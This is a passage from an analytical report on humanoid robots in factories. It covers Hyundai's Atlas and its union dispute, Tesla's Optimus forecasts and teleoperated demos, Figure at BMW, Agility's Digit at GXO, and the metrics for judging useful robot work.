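Atlas could reduce Hyundai workers' pay without replacing them, because the company has paid its factory staff by the hour for nearly 60 years, according to Financial News (2026). For example, someone who works 45 hours a week and earns time and a half for the last five would lose about 16% of their weekly pay if Atlas made those five hours unnecessary. The union therefore asked for a fixed monthly salary, so that shorter hours would give workers more free time without reducing their income. The joint study that the two sides agreed on in July is supposed to examine the idea.

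A fixed salary protects workers' income better than their jobs. If Hyundai had to pay people for hours that a robot had taken over, it would save money only by employing fewer people. The union, which so far has neither fixed pay nor job guarantees, therefore has good reason to want both.

The union also argued that three workers who each earn 100 million won a year cost Hyundai 300 million won, while a robot costs little beyond maintenance once the company has bought it. The financial industry estimates the price of an Atlas at about 200 million won. The union's comparison overstates the savings if it assumes that one Atlas would replace all three workers, since the robot would have to match a person's speed for three shifts a day. But the workers' fear is reasonable even if Atlas turns out to be fairly slow. A robot that worked half as fast as a person for two shifts a day would do one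 worker's job, and at the union's wage figure it would recover its price in two years, before maintenance costs.

Most of the job losses would probably fall on people Hyundai would otherwise have hired. The company can shrink its workforce by not replacing workers who retire, and the union warned in its newsletter that robots would give Hyundai a convenient excuse to avoid hiring, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026). At the August rally, Kim Byung-chul, a Hyundai worker and vice president of the Metal Workers' Union, said, "We are concerned about the future generation", according to Arise News' *Hyundai Workers Stage First Full Strike In A Decade*. Union officials at the rally argued that AI also threatened research and engineering jobs.

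Robots in Georgia could also eliminate jobs in South Korea. The union objected in January to Hyundai moving production to the Metaplant, according to Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval*. Hyundai intends to raise that plant's capacity to 500,000 cars a year by 2028. If Atlas makes American production cheaper, Hyundai will have more reason to build cars in Georgia instead of Ulsan. A veto over robots in Korean factories wouldn't prevent that move, which is a serious weakness in the union's January position.

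### Hyundai's case

Hyundai says it needs advanced technology to stay competitive, and it has some reason to worry. Its operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026, after the United States imposed tariffs. In the second quarter it fell by 20.8% despite record revenue, according to CBT News. In July the company expected to miss its global sales target for the year, as Chinese carmakers gained in Europe and its sales weakened at home.

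If rivals cut costs with humanoids and Hyundai can't, the company could lose sales and its workers could lose jobs anyway. The Korea JoongAng Daily makes this argument about Tesla, which has no company-wide union to negotiate with. The argument depends on humanoids being cheaper than people, which Hyundai has yet to show for Atlas. Using robots in Ulsan also wouldn't remove the American tariffs, which caused much of the fall in Hyundai's profits.

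Preventing injuries is a stronger argument for Atlas. Hyundai says the robot will make factory work safer and less taxing by taking over jobs with repetitive motions and heavy loads, Axios reported. Few people would want to do parts sequencing for 30 years. But Hyundai hasn't published injury rates for the jobs it wants to give to Atlas, so outsiders can't estimate how many injuries the robot would prevent. Workers would also benefit only if Hyundai had lighter jobs to offer them afterwards, which is the sort of guarantee the union asked for.

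Jang Jaehoon, a vice chairman of Hyundai Motor Group, said at CES that robots would also create new types of work, such as training and maintaining the machines. They certainly will, but probably fewer jobs than they replace. If each of Hyundai's planned 25,000 Atlas robots worked at half a person's speed for two shifts, together they would do the work of 25,000 people. If one person on each shift could look after ten robots, the fleet would need 5,000 people. Hyundai therefore can't expect the new jobs to make up for the old ones unless cheaper cars bring many more sales.

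The new jobs may also be in the United States, where they wouldn't help a 50-year-old assembly worker in Ulsan. The training centre is in Georgia, and Hyundai plans to build both the robots and their actuators in the US.

Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, advised companies in South Korea to get the unions "on board" and persuade them that automation supports their members. She told the Korea JoongAng Daily that Germany's strong unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. Bieller represents the robot industry, but her example suggests that a powerful union won't necessarily keep robots out. Workers are more likely to cooperate if they know what will happen to their jobs, and Hyundai has not yet told its Korean workers.

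### The workers in Georgia

Atlas will go to the Metaplant in Georgia first, in 2028, and the August deal doesn't cover the workers there. None of the reports on the dispute mentions a union at the plant, and most foreign-owned car plants in the American South have none. American employers have to bargain over a change like this only where a union represents the staff. Without one, Hyundai can bring in Atlas when it likes, and the workers would have to rely on the company's goodwill or on being hard to replace.

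In other ways they are better placed than the workers in South Korea. Their plant is new and growing, so Atlas may slow hiring there before it threatens existing jobs. They also stand to gain from the shift of production that the Korean union fears.

The best available evidence on how Hyundai combines robots and people comes from the Metaplant, although nearly all of it concerns ordinary industrial robots. The plant opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, about one robot for every two people, compared with one for every seven in a traditional car factory, according to Huxiu. If that count is comparable with the 2026 figures, the number of robots has since risen by at least a third while employment has hardly changed. Hyundai can fairly point out that the plant didn't shrink its workforce as it automated, but the union can reply that the plant grew without hiring many people.

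Nobody has yet been able to measure how Atlas itself affects jobs. If Hyundai applies its promise of openness to the results in Georgia, the Korean union may learn about those effects before the robots reach its own plants. The 2029 wage talks would probably be the first in which the union could use a full year of those results.

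## Tesla's Optimus

Tesla makes Optimus, the humanoid robot that people most often compare with Atlas. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced it in 2021. On December 3, 2026, he told shareholders that the robot could eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). So far Tesla has reported no revenue from Optimus, and it hasn't set a price or opened orders.

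### A robot that copies the human body

Optimus is in its third version, V3. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Tesla (2026) said V3 weighs 70 kilograms, which is 20 less than Atlas, but did not give its height. The second version stood about 1.73 metres tall, and V3 is probably close to that because Tesla wants the robot to have human proportions.

Tesla modeled Optimus closely on the human body, while Boston Dynamics departed from it wherever it saw an advantage, giving Atlas joints that can turn continuously, forearms that swing past the upper arms and four-fingered hands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors that Optimus V3 matches people in function as well as appearance so that it can learn by watching them. If a robot's hand has the same fingers and joints as a person's, software can translate video of a worker's hand into robot movements fairly directly.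 With a four-fingered hand, engineers first have to decide which of its movements correspond to the worker's.

This choice requires a very complicated hand. Tesla wants the hand to be at least as dexterous as a human one, and in late 2024 the company showed a version with 22 degrees of freedom. Tendons pull the fingers, much as in a human hand. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware and said the robot's custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk added that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as skin does.

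### Learning from factory workers

Elluswamy said Optimus learns first by observing Tesla's factory workers and from films on the internet. A dedicated team adds a small number of high-quality demonstrations. He said large numbers of robots will then practise by reinforcement learning in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy.

Boston Dynamics also uses demonstrations and reinforcement learning, but its operators record most demonstrations through the robot itself, and Atlas does nearly all its trial and error in simulation. Tesla's method could supply far more data, because its staff are doing the work anyway. But Rodney Brooks's objection that a film of a hand doesn't record what the hand felt applies more to Tesla's method. The Academy partly answers this objection, because a practising robot can measure the forces in its own joints.

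Musk said in October that Tesla would build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the Academy, because it has no fleet of robots collecting data the way its cars do. In about ten minutes, 10,000 robots would record as many hours of data as Toyota Research Institute's whole collection. But Tesla has to build the robots first, and unlike simulation, physical practice wears out their hands. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla also plans to use simulation.

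The two companies also differ on how much of the robot's control to leave to a neural network. Atlas's policy, which was trained on demonstrations, still relies on a hand-designed controller for balance, whereas Tesla describes its approach as "pixels in, controls out", with one trained system turning camera images into motor commands. In October Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's architecture, so the design may change.

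### Forecasts and results

| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Useful factory tasks by the end of the year | Trials with a few robots |
| 2025 | 10,000 robots | No published count and no useful factory work |
| 2026 | V3 on show by March, a high-volume line starting late in the year | Early production by October, no published count, V3 still without a release date |
| 2027 | A useful robot made at scale in the fourth quarter, first outside deliveries around the end of the year | Not yet due |

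Musk made the 2024 forecast on Tesla's April 2024 earnings call, where he also said Tesla might sell Optimus to other companies by the end of 2025. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026) dates the forecast of 10,000 robots to January 2025. Tesla had planned to reach mass production that year but delayed it, according to the brokerage Longport, which lists the hands and the need for a new supply chain as the main challenges. In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that no Optimus was doing useful work in a Tesla factory.

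In October 2025 Musk said that a V3 prototype would be ready to show in the first quarter of 2026 and that a line designed to make a million robots a year would start towards the end of that year, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The line started on time, but the unveiling slipped to July or August, and Tesla then talked of releasing a video first. Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) reported that pictures of a gold-and-black V3 leaked in September, before any unveiling.

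By the December meeting, V3 was eight months late and Musk still gave no release date, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026). That article and 尝鲜派's both give the fourth quarter of 2026 for production at scale, which is a delay for 2027. Tesla therefore seems to have started manufacturing a robot it had not formally shown to the public.

In April 2024 the first outside sales were supposed to be about 20 months away. In December 2026 they were about 13 months away, so the expected wait had shortened by seven months over 32 months. At that pace the first customer would get a robot in late 2031. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line, which it didn't have in 2024. Still, the end of 2027 looks more like a best case than a likely date.

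### The production line in Fremont

In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and turn their lines in Fremont, California, into an Optimus factory. It also warned that output would rise slowly (MarketBeat, 2026). On October 21 Tesla said that production had begun. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk told investors the "vast majority" of the line was in place and that reaching its full rate would take a year or perhaps longer. The full rate is about 20,000 robots a week, at which the line could build as many robots in nine days as Hyundai has ordered in total from Atlas production.

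Tesla has not disclosed how many Optimus robots it has built. It calls the current stage an "Early Ramp" and gives no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Tesla says the first robots off the line meet its standard for mass production. Tesla's third-quarter report contains no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales and leaves the robot's production capacity blank, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Musk gave no count in December either, according to Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*.

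An Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and production can go only as fast as the scarcest one arrives. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being in stock on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of having all 10,000 would be 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The line would stand idle on most days. Carmakers have the same problem, but they can buy many of their parts from established suppliers. Musk says that Optimus has "no supply chain" and that everything on it is new.

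The gears may be the worst shortage. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears used in robot joints, which is six times the world's current output, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位, in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). All the harmonic reducers made today would be enough for about 167,000 robots a year. When a shareholder raised the problem in December, Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears and named no suppliers.

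Boston Dynamics may also run short of gears, but it has fewer new parts to learn to make than Tesla does, because Atlas uses only two types of actuator and its parts are designed for existing car suppliers.

Tesla is already building a second Optimus factory, in Austin, Texas. Musk hopes it will eventually build 10 million fourth-version robots a year, a target he called aspirational. With the same number of gears in each robot, that output would require about 60 times the world's current gear supply.

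### What Optimus does in Tesla's factories

In May 2024 Tesla released a video of Optimus sorting battery cells and said it was testing a few robots at one of its factories. The job resembles the sorting that Atlas practises, although battery cells are all small and identical. Musk's admission in January 2026 means these trials had still not led to useful work.

He made a similar concession, probably unintentionally, on the second-quarter call. He told investors that no humanoid could yet do general tasks and that Optimus would be the first, which means Optimus couldn't do them yet either. In October he said Tesla still had to improve the robot's intelligence and its electrical and mechanical design, and to make it durable enough to last longer than a month. He expected to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and said the first outside customers would use Optimus for industrial jobs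 that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

Tesla has therefore started the production line about a year before it expects the robot to be ready. This makes some sense if most of the early robots go to the Academy, where they can be useful for training even if they break often. It also means that readers won't be able to tell from any production figures Tesla publishes how many robots are doing work a person would otherwise have done.

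### Robots with hidden operators

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, and Musk wrote in a later post that the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

The best-known case came at Tesla's "We, Robot" event on October 10, 2024, where Musk presented Optimus alongside the Cybercab, a driverless taxi. Optimus robots walked among the guests, poured drinks and chatted. From the stage, Musk encouraged people to approach them but didn't tell the audience that staff were helping to operate them. Some guests asked the robots about this, and an operator replied through one of them that a person was assisting it that day. Bloomberg confirmed the remote control a few days later, citing people familiar with the event.

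At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot that was handing out water bottles knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. The gesture looked just like taking off a virtual-reality headset, so an operator was very probably controlling the robot remotely.

Boston Dynamics was only somewhat more open at CES, where it told reporters that Atlas had a human pilot but did not mention this in its press release. Musk said on the second-quarter call that the impressive robot demonstrations on the internet are "pre-programmed or remote controlled". This was true of several of Tesla's own demonstrations but not of all the others, since Atlas sorted roof mouldings at CES without anyone steering its arms.

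In October, Musk promised to release a film, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. The film would be more informative than the parties if Tesla also disclosed how many attempts it filmed.

### Why Tesla might still succeed

Tesla knows how to manufacture complicated machines in large numbers. It made 464,391 cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,000 a day, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Tesla also makes nearly all the equipment for the Optimus line, so its engineers can change the line when the robot changes. This manufacturing ability is a big advantage over a startup, but a smaller one over Boston Dynamics, whose parent group makes more cars than Tesla.

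The two companies differ more clearly in their finances. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development that quarter and had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. At that rate, it spends as much in 13 days as Boston Dynamics lost in all of 2025. The spending contributed to a 56% fall in Tesla's quarterly operating profit from a year earlier, but the company can afford to build thousands of robots that earn nothing.

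Tesla's self-driving team now trains Optimus, using the same approach of turning camera images into controls. By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, which is evidence that the team can take a trained system from demonstrations into daily use.

However, driving is a poor guide to handling objects. A car's software controls steering, acceleration and braking, while the hand that Tesla showed in 2024 has 22 joints to control. A factory robot also has to touch things all day with the right amount of force, whereas a car mostly has to avoid contact. And Tesla could learn to drive from millions of cars its customers had bought, but it has no similar fleet of robots.

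The cost target is the most attractive part of the plan. In January 2025 Musk predicted that an Optimus would cost less than $20,000 to make once Tesla was building a million a year. 凤凰网科技 reports that the cost is now approaching what Tesla expects to pay to build a Cybercab, which starts at $29,990. That comparison presumably refers to robots made in volume, because the first few off a new line cost far more. Early Atlas robots may cost $130,000 or more to build.

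A half-speed robot costing $30,000 needs about six months to pay for itself, by the earlier calculation for Atlas. If it wore out after one month, it would have saved only $5,000. Tesla's low price is therefore worth little until the company fixes the hands and gears.

Musk also has personal reasons to be optimistic in public. One goal of the pay award that shareholders approved for him in 2025 is the delivery of a million robots, and much of Tesla's share price depends on businesses that barely exist yet. Hyundai's chair has a similar interest in Boston Dynamics.

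### Proof of useful work

| | Atlas | Optimus |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence of autonomous work | Sorting roof racks in Georgia with a television crew present, and roof mouldings live at CES | Tesla's own film of battery-cell sorting |
| Published success rate on a factory job | None | None |
| Regular production work by December 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Robots built | About four a month in spring 2026 | Not disclosed |
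| First use by an outside company | Tests at GlobalFoundries due in early 2027 | Deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |

Musk has claimed that nobody is close to Tesla. Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng look at least as far along. The evidence favours Atlas on useful work, mainly because outsiders have watched it do a factory task without an operator. Its lead is small because the trials were short and engineers had prepared the robot for them.

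Tesla is ahead of Hyundai in preparing to manufacture its robot. It has installed most of a very large production line, while Hyundai has yet to confirm a site for its robot factory. That lead will matter only once Optimus can do a job reliably. Neither company has published a result comparable to the 96% success rate that Google DeepMind reported for Apptronik's Apollo 2 in Mercedes-Benz plants.

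## Figure, Agility and other robots tried in factories

Two American startups, Figure and Agility Robotics, have run humanoid robots in other companies' buildings for months. Neither Boston Dynamics nor Tesla has reported doing that with Atlas or Optimus. Figure's robot loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant during 2025, and Agility's Digit has moved plastic containers in a Georgia warehouse since 2024. Both jobs are narrower than the parts sequencing Hyundai plans for Atlas in 2028, but they are the best evidence so far of what a humanoid can do for a paying or prospective customer.

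### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In the body shop at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a worker takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in place while industrial robots weld them. Figure 02, Figure AI's second humanoid, did this job. It had to place three parts on the fixture in each cycle, each to within five millimetres and in about two seconds, according to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

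Figure judged the robot by three measures. The cycle time had to be 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading once the fixture's door opened. The robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles in each shift. The goal was zero interventions per shift, meaning that no one had to pause or reset the robot.

The accuracy target is about as strict as the 99.7% that Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics says is expected on factory lines. If a robot gets all three parts right 99% of the time, it gets each part right about 99.7% of the time (the cube root of 0.99). A robot at exactly 99% would still fail about four times in a ten-hour shift, which has room for 428 cycles of 84 seconds. It would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself to need no help.

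Figure published these targets without the results, but its totals allow a rough check on speed. The robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, which is about 30,000 cycles at an average of 150 seconds each. At the required 84 seconds, it could have loaded about 160,000 parts in the same time, so it delivered a little more than half of what that pace would allow. The average includes any waiting for the line and any slow early work, so Figure 02 may have met the target when everything was running well.

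The robot helped build more than 30,000 BMW X3s, but it contributed little to each one. The 90,000 parts it handled work out to about three per car, and a car body usually has a few hundred sheet-metal parts.

In February 2026, BMW Group gave the same totals as Figure for hours, parts and cars, and confirmed the ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. It did not say whether it had counted these itself or taken the numbers from Figure. Figure says the project lasted 11 months, while BMW says ten. BMW says the robot added "measurable" value but gives no measurement. But its engineers also found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to regular shifts faster than they had expected, and Figure had no control over that judgement.

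Only Figure has described the failures. It reports "minimal" hardware failures, again without a count, and says the forearm failed most often. The forearm has to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space and still shed heat. It also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, Figure removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the main computer.

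### The dispute over Figure's "fleet"

Figure and BMW announced a commercial agreement in January 2024, and that August BMW Group reported a successful trial lasting several weeks. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, later described a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations", according to EVXL's *Figure AI's Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025). In April 2025, Del Rey's *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* questioned whether Adcock was exaggerating.

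BMW's description was much more modest. As of May 2025, one Figure 02 was working during production hours, on a single task (Reed, *Figure AI’s BMW Deal*). Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage. When an interviewer at a conference in June asked him whether the BMW project was a pilot or had commercial value, he talked about the technical benefits of having robots on a factory floor but gave no specifics (Temkin, 2025, *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*).

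Figure's own totals later showed that the sceptics were right about the scale. Assembly Magazine (2025) counted two robots in the whole project and called it a pilot. The totals also suggest that most of the work came after the argument started. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks, which is close to the six months of daily running that Figure reports. The project had ended by late November 2025, so the daily shifts probably began around May.

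Still, the robot did real work on a live production line, more than some readers of the Fortune article may have expected. An accurate account from Adcock would have made a good story.

### Figure 03 starts on parts sequencing

In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03 would start work in Spartanburg on parts sequencing, the same job Boston Dynamics chose for Atlas. A small automated train or a mobile robot will take each filled cart to the line. BMW and Figure began work on parts sequencing at an operating plant about two years before Hyundai expects to.

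Figure 03 has touch sensors and a camera in each palm, which should help with a problem Atlas often has, when its hand hides a part from its head cameras. Figure 03 also has soft coverings for safety and charges wirelessly. In its announcement, BMW doesn't give a number of robots or a target speed, and says development will continue in parallel at the plant and at Figure. That sounds like an early trial, so the two-year lead may shrink.

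### Digit's containers

Agility's record is longer than Figure's, though the work is simpler. Digit is about 1.75 metres tall, with legs that bend like a bird's and grippers instead of human-looking hands. It mainly carries totes, the plastic bins warehouses use to move goods.

GXO, a large American logistics company, first tried Agility Robotics' Digit in late 2023 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles orders for the clothing brand Spanx. In June 2024 GXO and Agility signed a multi-year rental contract, which Agility called the first of its kind. Mobile robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor, and Agility's fleet software coordinates the handover. Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025.

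That is a slow pace for a warehouse. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, divides the total by about 510 days and gets 196 totes a day, roughly what one person could move in a shift or less. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that Agility's October 2026 slides list three robots at GXO. If all three were there throughout, each moved about 65 totes a day. The warehouse may have sent Digit few totes, but neither company has published the hours worked or the hourly rate, which would show whether that explains the pace.

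GXO was still quoting "more than 100,000" in October 2026. At the earlier pace, the total would have been around 165,000 by then. Either nobody had updated the figure or Digit had done much less in its second year.

Agility has other customers too. Two of them, Schaeffler and Toyota, are manufacturers, so their use of Digit is closer to what Hyundai plans:

| Customer | What Digit does there | Robots |
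|---|---|---|
| Schaeffler, car parts | Eight-hour daily shifts in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025 | Three according to Schaeffler, eight according to Agility |
| Toyota's Canadian car plants | Rental agreement in February 2026 after a pilot | Seven under contract, three going in by April |
| Mercado Libre, online retail | Agreement announced in December 2025 | Not published |

The information on Schaeffler shifts comes from New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), and most of the robot counts come from Nexithon Technologies. Agility Robotics (2026) says Toyota will use Digit to support manufacturing, supply-chain and logistics work. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, which is over 50 times Figure's total at BMW.

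Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and has tested Digit several times, but doesn't appear to be using it now. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility said it had completed multiple pilots there and looked forward to working with Amazon again once its next robot was ready.

### Behind the barrier

Every version of Agility's Digit robot before the newest had to work behind physical barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said a warehouse couldn't install 150 robots if each needed a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres).

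The barrier also keeps the robot from walking over to a different job, and the ability to do that is most of the reason for building a humanoid.

Digit 5, the new model, is supposed to make the barrier unnecessary by stopping or sitting down when people come near. It can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from 35. Its battery lasts 90 minutes, down from about four hours for Digit 4, but charges in nine minutes, so the robot could work up to 91% of the time. Atlas, which swaps batteries, could work nearly 99% of the time, based on Boston Dynamics' figures.

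钛媒体 reports that the materials for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000 at launch, up from $125,000 for Digit 4, partly because of the added sensors and safety computers. Agility expects this to fall to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 robots a year, which matches industry estimates for a mass-produced Atlas. By November 2026, Agility had built about ten Digit 5s. General sales should start at the end of 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the robot can work unfenced all day without stopping too often to be useful.

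### Does Digit pay for itself?

Agility went public on November 5, 2026, and its filings are the first detailed public accounts of an American humanoid business. It sold $1.8 million of robots and services in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of those sales were to related parties, such as shareholders. In the first half of 2026, revenue was only $174,362.

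Agility quotes about $8,500 a month to rent Digit 5, plus a $25,000 setup fee. At that rent, the revenue for the first half of 2026 would cover between three and four robots. The older contracts may be cheaper, and some of the work may be free trials, but either way the nine sites weren't bringing in much money.

The company compares the rent with the cost of a warehouse worker, $30.50 an hour including benefits. The comparison is simple to turn into a requirement:

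8,500 ÷ 30.50 ≈ 279 hours of human work a month

If Digit worked 20 hours a day, or about 600 hours a month, it could break even at 46% of a person's speed. On a single eight-hour weekday shift, like the one at Schaeffler, it would have to work 1.6 times as fast as a person to break even. Agility cares so much about charging time because a slow robot can pay for itself if it hardly ever stops.

GXO's experience so far suggests that Digit does not yet pay for itself. Chief executive Patrick Kelleher said in August that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*. He said GXO had not earned a return on its humanoids and expected to wait a couple of years for one.

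GXO still agreed in October to use Digit at two more sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. They will start with Digit 4 and move to Digit 5 later (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, took this as a sign that GXO was very impressed. 钛媒体 more plausibly suggests that GXO is paying to gain experience before the robots improve. Even so, a repeat order from a customer that has used the robot for two years is good evidence in Digit's favor, and Atlas has no comparable order.

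Agility's largest order is weaker evidence. It covers 1,000 Digit 5 robots and is worth more than $300 million, but it comes from one unnamed customer that is a related party and gets the right to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. The order closely resembles Hyundai's order for Atlas, since both buyers gain if the robot maker's value rises. But Agility's contract requires the robots to reach agreed rates of work on each task before the customer takes the next batch, while Hyundai has published no performance conditions.

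### Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz

Apptronik's Apollo 2 has the clearest published success rate of any humanoid. Google DeepMind reported that it succeeded 96% of the time at sorting brackets in Mercedes-Benz plants, the same kind of job that Atlas and Figure 03 are learning. The result does not include a count of how often people helped.

GXO has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years if the trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first would arrive in North America in late 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers in August, so the letter probably doesn't mean that GXO has chosen Apollo over the others.

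### Measuring useful work

In a trial, engineers find out whether a robot can do a job. In a working deployment, the plant relies on the robot and would have to replace it if it left. Cycle time, success rate and interventions per hour show most of the difference. A factory also needs to know how long the robot runs between breakdowns, because its availability depends on this and on the time each repair takes:

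availability = hours between failures ÷ (hours between failures + hours to repair)

If "minimal" hardware failures at BMW meant ten in 1,250 hours, Figure 02 ran for an average of 125 hours between failures. If each repair took five hours, it would have been available 96% of the time. A robot that failed every 20 hours and took as long to repair would be available only 80% of the time. If Boston Dynamics' technicians really can replace a limb in five minutes, Atlas could fail that often and still be available more than 99% of the time, provided a technician was on hand and the fault was in a limb.

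The last measure, cost per part, combines the others:

cost per part = (robot's hourly cost + hourly cost of helping and repairing it) ÷ correct parts per hour

At an assumed rent of $8,500 a month, each Digit at GXO would cost $144,500 over 17 months. Spread over 100,000 totes, that is $1.45 a tote if one robot did all the work, or $4.34 if three worked throughout, excluding any help or repairs. A person who moved 50 totes an hour would cost 61 cents a tote. On these assumptions, Digit costs about two to seven times as much as a person. 钛媒体 used a different method and reached the same range, guessing that the robot is five to fifteen times slower than a person. The agreement is partly luck, because GXO's actual rent and a worker's actual pace at that station are unknown.

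| Measure | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 s required, about 150 s on average from the totals | Not published | Not published |
| Success rate | Target above 99% of cycles, result not published | About 98% "while on-task" | 96% |
| Interventions per hour | Target of zero per shift, result not published | Not published | Not published |
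| Hours between failures | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Cost per part | Not published | Roughly $1.45 to $4.34 a tote, estimated | Not published |

An Atlas column would be empty because Boston Dynamics published none of these figures for its roof-rack trial in Georgia. The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable. Agility's rate excludes the time when Digit is off task, so a robot could score 98% on that measure even if it stood idle for half the day.

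Makers with excellent numbers would have good commercial reasons to publish them. Some customers may insist on secrecy, but because so many of the same numbers are missing, the most likely explanation is that they are still unflattering.

### Would wheels do the job?

The jobs in this table hardly need legs. Figure 02 took about 1.2 million steps at BMW and covered more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). That is about 40 steps of around 27 centimetres per cycle, or 11 metres of walking on a factory floor. A robot on wheels could move back and forth just as well. At Flowery Branch, Digit moves totes from one fixed height to another inside an enclosure, and a fixed arm would probably do this faster.

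Wheeled machines already get around both buildings. BMW says automated transport robots bring nearly all the material to the line in the Spartanburg body shop, and mobile robots carry the totes to Digit. Wheels could also cover the last few metres that a humanoid walks.

Legged humanoids are also less predictable near people than wheeled ones and pose a greater risk, according to Claims Journal. A wheeled robot can usually just stop, but Digit 5, which has legs, needs a way to sit down.

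Agility replies, in part, that it chose its design for the work. Its co-founder, Jonathan Hurst, told investors that the company never set out to build something that looks like a person (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Legs can also climb steps and kerbs that would stop many wheeled robots. But even unloading lorries, one of the jobs Kelleher most wants a humanoid to do, doesn't require legs, since Boston Dynamics' wheeled robot, Stretch, already unloads trailers.

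A better reply is that a humanoid could do other jobs for the rest of the day. Suppose a fixed machine costs $100,000 and has five hours of work a day. Three such machines for three jobs would cost $300,000, while one $200,000 humanoid could do all 15 hours of work if it were as fast as they are. At half their speed it would need 30 hours, so the plant would have to buy two humanoids for $400,000, more than the fixed machines cost. The makers' case therefore depends on a robot that is both quick and able to switch jobs. 钛媒体 estimates that a Digit does useful work for only about 15% of the hours in a year, though this rests on guesses about how many robots are at each site. Figure 02 at BMW and Digit at GXO each did one job, so neither has shown that it can switch between jobs in this way.

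钛媒体 suggests that humanoids offer Amazon little because it has already designed its warehouses around machines, and that they are more useful in places still laid out for people. If so, Atlas's value may be harder to prove at the Metaplant, one of the most heavily automated car plants in the world, than at an older factory.

Even switching between jobs doesn't clearly require legs. At its Leipzig plant, BMW is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid built by the Swedish technology group Hexagon, and wants it to work on both battery assembly and component manufacturing. AEON had begun production tasks by June 2026 while still training for others, according to Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026). BMW now has a legged humanoid in South Carolina and a wheeled one in Germany. It could run both on the same sequencing job and compare the cost per part, which would be a much better test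 of legs than anything the robots' makers have published.

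## Chinese makers and the other humanoids at CES 2026

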